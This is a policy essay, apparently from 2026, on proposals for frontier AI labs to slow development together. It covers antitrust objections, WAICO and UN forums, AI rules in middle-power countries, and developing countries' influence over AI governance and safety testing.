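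Companies can also keep learning under a cap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's point that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. If the leader's model stayed at 110 for three quarters while its researchers found improvements worth 10 points a quarter, it could jump to about 140 soon after the cap lifted. The follower would have matched the leader's existing model but not its knowledge of how to train a better one. A limit meant to give safety researchers time could end in a sudden leap, which would be harder to prepare for than steady progress.

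### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is an obvious target. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The laboratories therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for legal protection before they agree on a common pace.

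Accounts differ about how much protection the laboratories want. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July is much narrower. Mills describes it as an exemption for laboratories that share information about threats. On that description, it might let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a new way of stealing models, but it would not let the two agree on how fast to build models.

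Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the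 customers who may have been harmed.

The complaint does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk, which seems unfair to a company trying to find out what the law allowed. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove an agreement. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours, but praising a competitor's proposal is not a promise to follow it. The companies describe the two biggest delays since then as their own decisions. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories "could individually use this measure", and lawyers may have influenced that wording.

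Critics object mainly to the antitrust exemption, and many of them accept that the companies should talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but also propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, is blunter: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need clearer guidance.

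Existing law probably allows most sharing of attack reports, test results and methods for monitoring models, provided the companies don't discuss prices or launch plans, because each company remains free to improve its products. An agreement on pace restricts output directly. But competitors can lawfully lobby together for legislation, so they could ask Congress to set the pace instead of agreeing on one themselves. The case for an exemption then depends on urgency, because Congress may take years and Amodei fears serious damage within months. A temporary exemption could deal with that if an agency approved and published the terms, and if companies outside the agreement could comment before it took effect. The broad version of the exemption would leave the four or five leaders to settle the terms among themselves.

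### What the laboratories have given up

The laboratories answer the charge of self-interest partly by pointing to what they have given up. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies have shown their competitors data on pretraining that laboratories normally keep secret.

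These losses are hard to measure. Six weeks is about half a quarter, so the leader in the example would lose about 5 points of its 30-point lead if it stopped while others continued. Anthropic probably lost less, because its smaller-scale research continues and it already has an unreleased model well ahead of the one it sells. A company whose best model was already on sale would lose more from the same delay.

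*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate supports Amodei's view that companies have to slow down together to make much difference. It also means that the delay is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for a slowdown that worked.

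Karpf thinks the sacrifice has clear limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had two consecutive profitable quarters before its stock market listing. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that it was not strong enough to delay the listing. Investors in a newly listed company will expect growth, so promises to slow down may become harder to keep when they matter most.

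Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a leader's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Mowshowitz, who worries more about AI than Karpf does, replies that by running that race Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". On this view, the proposals' main problem is that they are too weak to protect anyone, whatever effect they have on Anthropic's market share.

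### Who took part outside the United States

The known participants are nearly all American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, but belongs to an American company. Amodei's second step would admit frontier companies from any democratic country, which might one day include Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Neither was among the companies that Lehane said OpenAI had been working with. In calling for international but "US-led" standards, OpenAI assumes that other countries will join after Americans have set the direction.

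China has had a larger role than most American allies, because its laboratories are close enough to the frontier that a slowdown without them would be pointless. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised them. But he also wants the United States to keep its chip controls, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three bills to strengthen them. In the example, a leader that halves its speed keeps its lead over a foreign follower only if the follower's speed also halves. Amodei thinks chip controls can slow China without its consent, so the slowdown would be voluntary only for the American companies.

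Slower AI progress at the frontier could still help countries that had no part in the plans. Hospitals and banks that are slow to install patches would have longer to prepare for the next jump in AI's hacking ability. But a French or Canadian developer would reach OpenAI's first proposed limit after American developers had passed their own test, and it would need its safeguards approved under standards based on American monitoring methods. OpenAI has not proposed a body that the developer could appeal to.

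## Developing countries as authors of AI rules

Tuhu Nugraha's complaint about Claude Mythos is that developing countries lack access and also have no part in writing AI rules. The complaint also applies to much of the help they receive. A course in Shanghai might teach a Kenyan official to regulate AI, but it would not give Kenya a part in setting the criteria. A country has such a part when it can propose wording and others need its vote or cooperation to adopt the result.

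A hospital with unpatched software may well gain more this year from access than its government would from a seat on a committee. But access depends on whoever grants it, as foreign customers of Anthropic learned in June 2026. A government that had no part in setting the criteria for access has little ground to object when they change.

### Seats in international bodies

In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Developing countries have since gained places in several international forums, though none of these forums can restrict a model.

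| Forum | Who belongs | What it can do | What developing countries obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess research without prescribing policy | Regional balance and a co-chair |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss, and publish a summary | Capacity gaps and open models on the agenda |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Governments that chose to attend | Adopt voluntary declarations | A charter on access, and promises of multilingual testing |
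| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, one of them African | Compare methods and run joint tests | A seat for Kenya |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Run training and cooperation projects | One vote each on the council |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. Developing countries had pressed for help in building their own AI capacity, and the text covers the subject. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Losing the vote did the United States little harm, because the panel cannot require anything of an American company. The United States has also argued at a UN dialogue that heavy rules would stifle breakthroughs, according to CLAWS (2026), an Indian military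 think tank.

The New Delhi summit was the first in its series held in a developing country. As host, India moved the emphasis from catastrophic risk towards access, skills and economic benefits. The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, but its charter on access is voluntary. Several AI companies also promised to improve their testing in more languages and local settings. These promises bring developing countries closer to writing the rules because they affect what developers measure, though each developer still decides which result is good enough.

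The network of institutes does more technical work on criteria. Kenya is its only African member, and the founding group had none from Latin America or South Asia. In 2025 members tested models together in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which a group without Kenya might have left out. But Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in such partnerships the better-resourced side tends to set the agenda and the methods. In its national strategy, Kenya's government promises a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it has not yet set one up, so Kenya has less evidence of its own to bring.

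### China's claim to speak for developing countries

Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). They included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Russia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and the total soon reached 38.

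President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The voting rules partly support this claim. Sytnik's (2026) commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство*, explains that each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, that majority is 26 votes, so the others could in theory outvote China. Few American or European institutions offer Cameroon that much say. Sytnik nevertheless doubts that formal equality is enough, because a minority of countries controls the models, computing power, data and standards.

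The council also can vote on little that would bind China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three functions: building capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. None of these would let members set a limit on a Chinese model, inspect one before release, or appeal if Beijing cut off access. WAICO also excludes military uses of AI.

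Much of what WAICO offers is therefore aid. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If these were split evenly among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a difference to a small ministry, and some of the trainees may later negotiate rules. However, China decides how many places there are.

China also seems to have supplied much of the founding text. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in 2025. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media and politics, traces the agreement's "people-centered approach" to an initiative Xi announced in 2023. Other members may have changed details, but China had already chosen the project's purpose, headquarters and vocabulary when they joined.

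The members also make up only part of the developing world. Even if all 38 were developing countries, which Russia is not, they would equal less than a third of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Ludovika, the website of a Hungarian university, counts only 10 of Africa's 55 states among the first signatories, and only Brazil, Nicaragua, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America. It suggests that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China for large infrastructure projects, had little choice but to sign. Debt may have mattered, but Kenya also belongs to the mostly Western network of institutes, and a small country has good reason to join both.

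Countries may find it harder to belong to both the American and Chinese camps. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not do so. The same article describes a Chinese position paper that supports every country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. The Chinese position is more attractive to a government that resents foreign rules. But a right to govern AI at home would not give that government a say in what Chinese laboratories build or what Beijing lets them export.

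India stayed out of WAICO. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, warns that this commitment to strategic autonomy could leave India isolated as others write the norms. India made a similar choice when it refused to join the nuclear treaty. Decades later it used its bargaining power to win an exemption, something Togo could not count on being able to do.

American and European claims to serve everyone do no better on the same test. The European Union lets outsiders comment on its guidelines but not vote on its law, and American officials set the terms of chip licences and export packages. China offers developing countries a vote, the largest formal share of the three, but in an organisation with much less power than the European Union or the American government.

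WAICO may become more substantial. According to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and the foreign ministry said China would now work to get the organisation running. A good test of this will be whether members ever adopt a safety standard that inconveniences a Chinese company.

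### What countries without frontier developers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules that governments have written for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. None of the twenty has a frontier developer, and the study calls them AI middle powers. Schwab and colleagues do not count Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada as frontier developers, because the estimated compute for their models is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Only six of the twenty are low- or middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa.

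Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for duties to assess systemic risk, evaluate models, observe prohibitions and report serious incidents. They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. An AI model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the team recorded an absence, so that readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody examined.

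Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. South Africa had nothing that met the criteria, having withdrawn its draft national policy in April.

The study found 127 prohibitions. Ninety of them forbid a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Only 24, or about 19%, forbid a capability itself. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of these, Australia for six and India for three. About a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding, compared with half of those on use. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies the level of ability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

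One reason for this pattern is practical. A government can use its existing criminal law to punish someone who makes an illegal image, but to enforce a ban on a capability, it needs to test the model before release and have some power over the developer. Of the places in the study, only the EU and South Korea have binding law that requires developers to evaluate their models, and they differ on which models to cover. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and its law covers only models that are also state of the art and pose a severe risk.

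If governments negotiated an international ban on dangerous capabilities, most of these countries would therefore have little domestic practice to contribute. They would know much more about enforcing rules on use. Brazil's rules for its courts, for example, require officials to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, with corrective action if something goes wrong. This is one of only three reporting provisions in the study that set both a deadline and a consequence, and the other two are European.

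Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have also drafted bills that would place demanding duties on developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, these are the only texts outside the EU that would combine binding duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. None has passed. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two local experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

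The study uses an unrepresentative sample, leaves out military rules, and records what documents require rather than what officials do. The researchers built their categories from European, OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was likely to score well. A government that worried most about electronic waste or the loss of local languages could have written careful rules that the study would not count.

### Whether exclusion produces rules that fit badly

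In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that leading countries and companies write the standards that everyone else has to accept. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. On this view, it is unjust for people in these countries to bear the effects of decisions made without them, even if the resulting rules are good.

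Many developing countries have been excluded from writing AI rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, is open to countries around the world, but Schwab and colleagues report that only eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest rich OECD members. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after governments had adopted the text.

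Okolo and Raji also give some evidence that different authors would have written different rules. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The African Union's strategy of 2024 instead sorts risks by the kind of harm:

- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
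- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity.

A regulator working from the African list would ask a cloud company about its water use before asking about training compute. But the strategy is not binding, and it gives more detail on which harms matter than on how to measure them or when to intervene, so someone would still have to turn it into criteria.

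Rules written locally can also fit badly. One of the Chilean experts said that the government's text was closely modelled on the EU Act and that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. Okolo and Raji themselves find that a 2023 Nigerian bill lacks the technical detail and legal requirements it would need. A parliament short of specialists may copy a foreign law because it is the best draft available. The argument about fit therefore best supports giving these countries the staff and money to write rules, along with a seat from which to propose them.

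### How much leverage outsiders have

Sceptics reply that giving developing countries seats changes little. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks that countries without a frontier developer have at best marginal influence over how others build AI. He argues that they cannot tax or license the companies that matter, and that the US government will not accept international limits on its own industry. He advises these countries to concentrate on how their citizens and businesses use AI.

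A company can also meet local demands without changing its product. European privacy law forced many firms to rebuild the systems that stored people's data, and it was then cheaper to use the new systems everywhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model in every country and write extra documents for the strict ones. If Kenya required a risk report, the developer might supply it and leave the model unchanged.

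Testing is another weakness. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, among the most capable in the world, relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily, so Kenya surely relies on their goodwill too.

But the EU is also a counterexample, because it hosts no frontier developer by the study's definition and can still fine one or keep a model off its market. That power comes from hundreds of millions of fairly rich customers and a law that applies to anyone who sells to them. India and Brazil have some of the same leverage, though their customers spend less. Most African countries have very little individually. The sceptics are right about a government acting alone, but their argument applies less to a large group of countries that set the same conditions for entering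 their markets.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that developing countries have more influence than most people assume. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres that train advanced models. Some supply the workers who rate a model's answers so that developers can improve it. Others have programmers able to turn an open model into something more dangerous, so those countries' laws would matter to everyone. The paper's main examples are India and Singapore, though Singapore is now one of the richest countries in the world.

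These sources of influence have weakened since 2023. A country that hosts a data centre can set conditions for it, but exporters now need American licences to send advanced chips to several likely hosts, including Brazil and Malaysia. Companies can move rating work elsewhere if one government makes it more expensive. Programmers who modify open models, however, have become more important because those models have improved greatly. Abungu and colleagues suggest that these programmers should assess the risks of their changes, report them to a government agency, and seek approval if the risk is severe. A developing country could write and enforce this rule itself. The rule would catch careless companies but few criminals, because criminals would not report themselves.

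Abungu and colleagues also draw on diplomatic history. Developing countries persuaded the UN's trade and development conference to decide by consensus, although using consensus for AI rules would give the United States and China a veto as well. In climate law, developing countries won the principle that all countries share responsibility but rich ones owe more. An AI agreement could apply that principle by making leading developers pay for testing in poorer countries.

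Their nuclear example is less convincing. They credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a coalition of mostly developing countries, with making the non-proliferation treaty much more democratic. The movement did shape the debate at review conferences, but in 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers still removed disarmament commitments from the draft. Developing countries could protest and withhold consent, but they could not obtain the disarmament that the treaty had promised.

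International patent law provides a better precedent. Developing countries argued that public health should come before patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization declared that its patent agreement should not prevent governments from protecting health. The argument had force partly because Indian companies could make cheap generic medicines, which gave countries an alternative to patented ones. Open-weight models now give governments a similar alternative to closed models, but it is less secure because it depends on Chinese laboratories and American chips.

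Purchasing may be the form of influence most accessible to developing countries. Japan's guidelines require companies that sell generative AI to the government to test it and check it again after a major update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of such guidance understand it to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency merely recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Neither measure limits what a frontier model can do, but if the African Union's members bought AI for schools and hospitals under the same conditions, a developer might find it worthwhile to change the model itself.

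### Development first, and exposure to the risks

Even with more leverage, many of these governments might not demand limits on dangerous capabilities. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated each set of documents by hand for emphasis on development and attention to safety.

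All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. On safety the ratings varied:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania |

Most of the attention to safety went to problems that are already visible, such as disinformation, biased systems, privacy and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power in a few companies or about systems that escape human control. Ethiopia's prime minister said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI," and the country's leaders said little about safety in their speeches, although its strategy gave the subject a fair amount of attention.

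The ratings depend on two readers' judgement, and the study rated no governments outside Africa for comparison. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not unusual in putting adoption ahead of governance. India's agenda for the New Delhi summit and the Trump administration's speeches would probably score high on development too. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the study covers the governments that have thought most about the subject.

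One explanation is that safety is a luxury good, which governments buy after they have paid for electricity, clinics and schools. A health minister with too few nurses can save lives now with a tool that helps diagnose tuberculosis, whereas a national institute to test for loss of control would occupy scarce specialists and might never affect a developer in California. A government can reasonably leave that work to richer countries if it trusts them to do it.

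Iluobe and Selvan reply that the harms are already happening. Altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI has documented attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. They add that companies and optimistic political rhetoric help make safety look like an obstacle to growth. Their examples are stronger evidence for regulating current abuses than for worrying about catastrophe.

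A pandemic virus designed with AI would reach countries that had never trained a model, and those with the fewest hospital beds would probably suffer most. Poor countries therefore have a large stake in limits on AI's most dangerous abilities, even if they rank other problems higher. Putting development first also doesn't mean they consent to whatever limits Washington, Brussels or Beijing prefers. Those limits may be looser than poor countries need, or may deny them a tool they could use safely.

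A developing country may ask for safety tests that fit its own conditions whether its main concern is access to AI or safety. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and advice that is safe in a well-equipped clinic can be harmful in one without a laboratory. A health ministry that plans to put a model in every clinic needs to know about such failures before it signs the contract, and it is better placed than a developer in San Francisco to say what the tests should cover.
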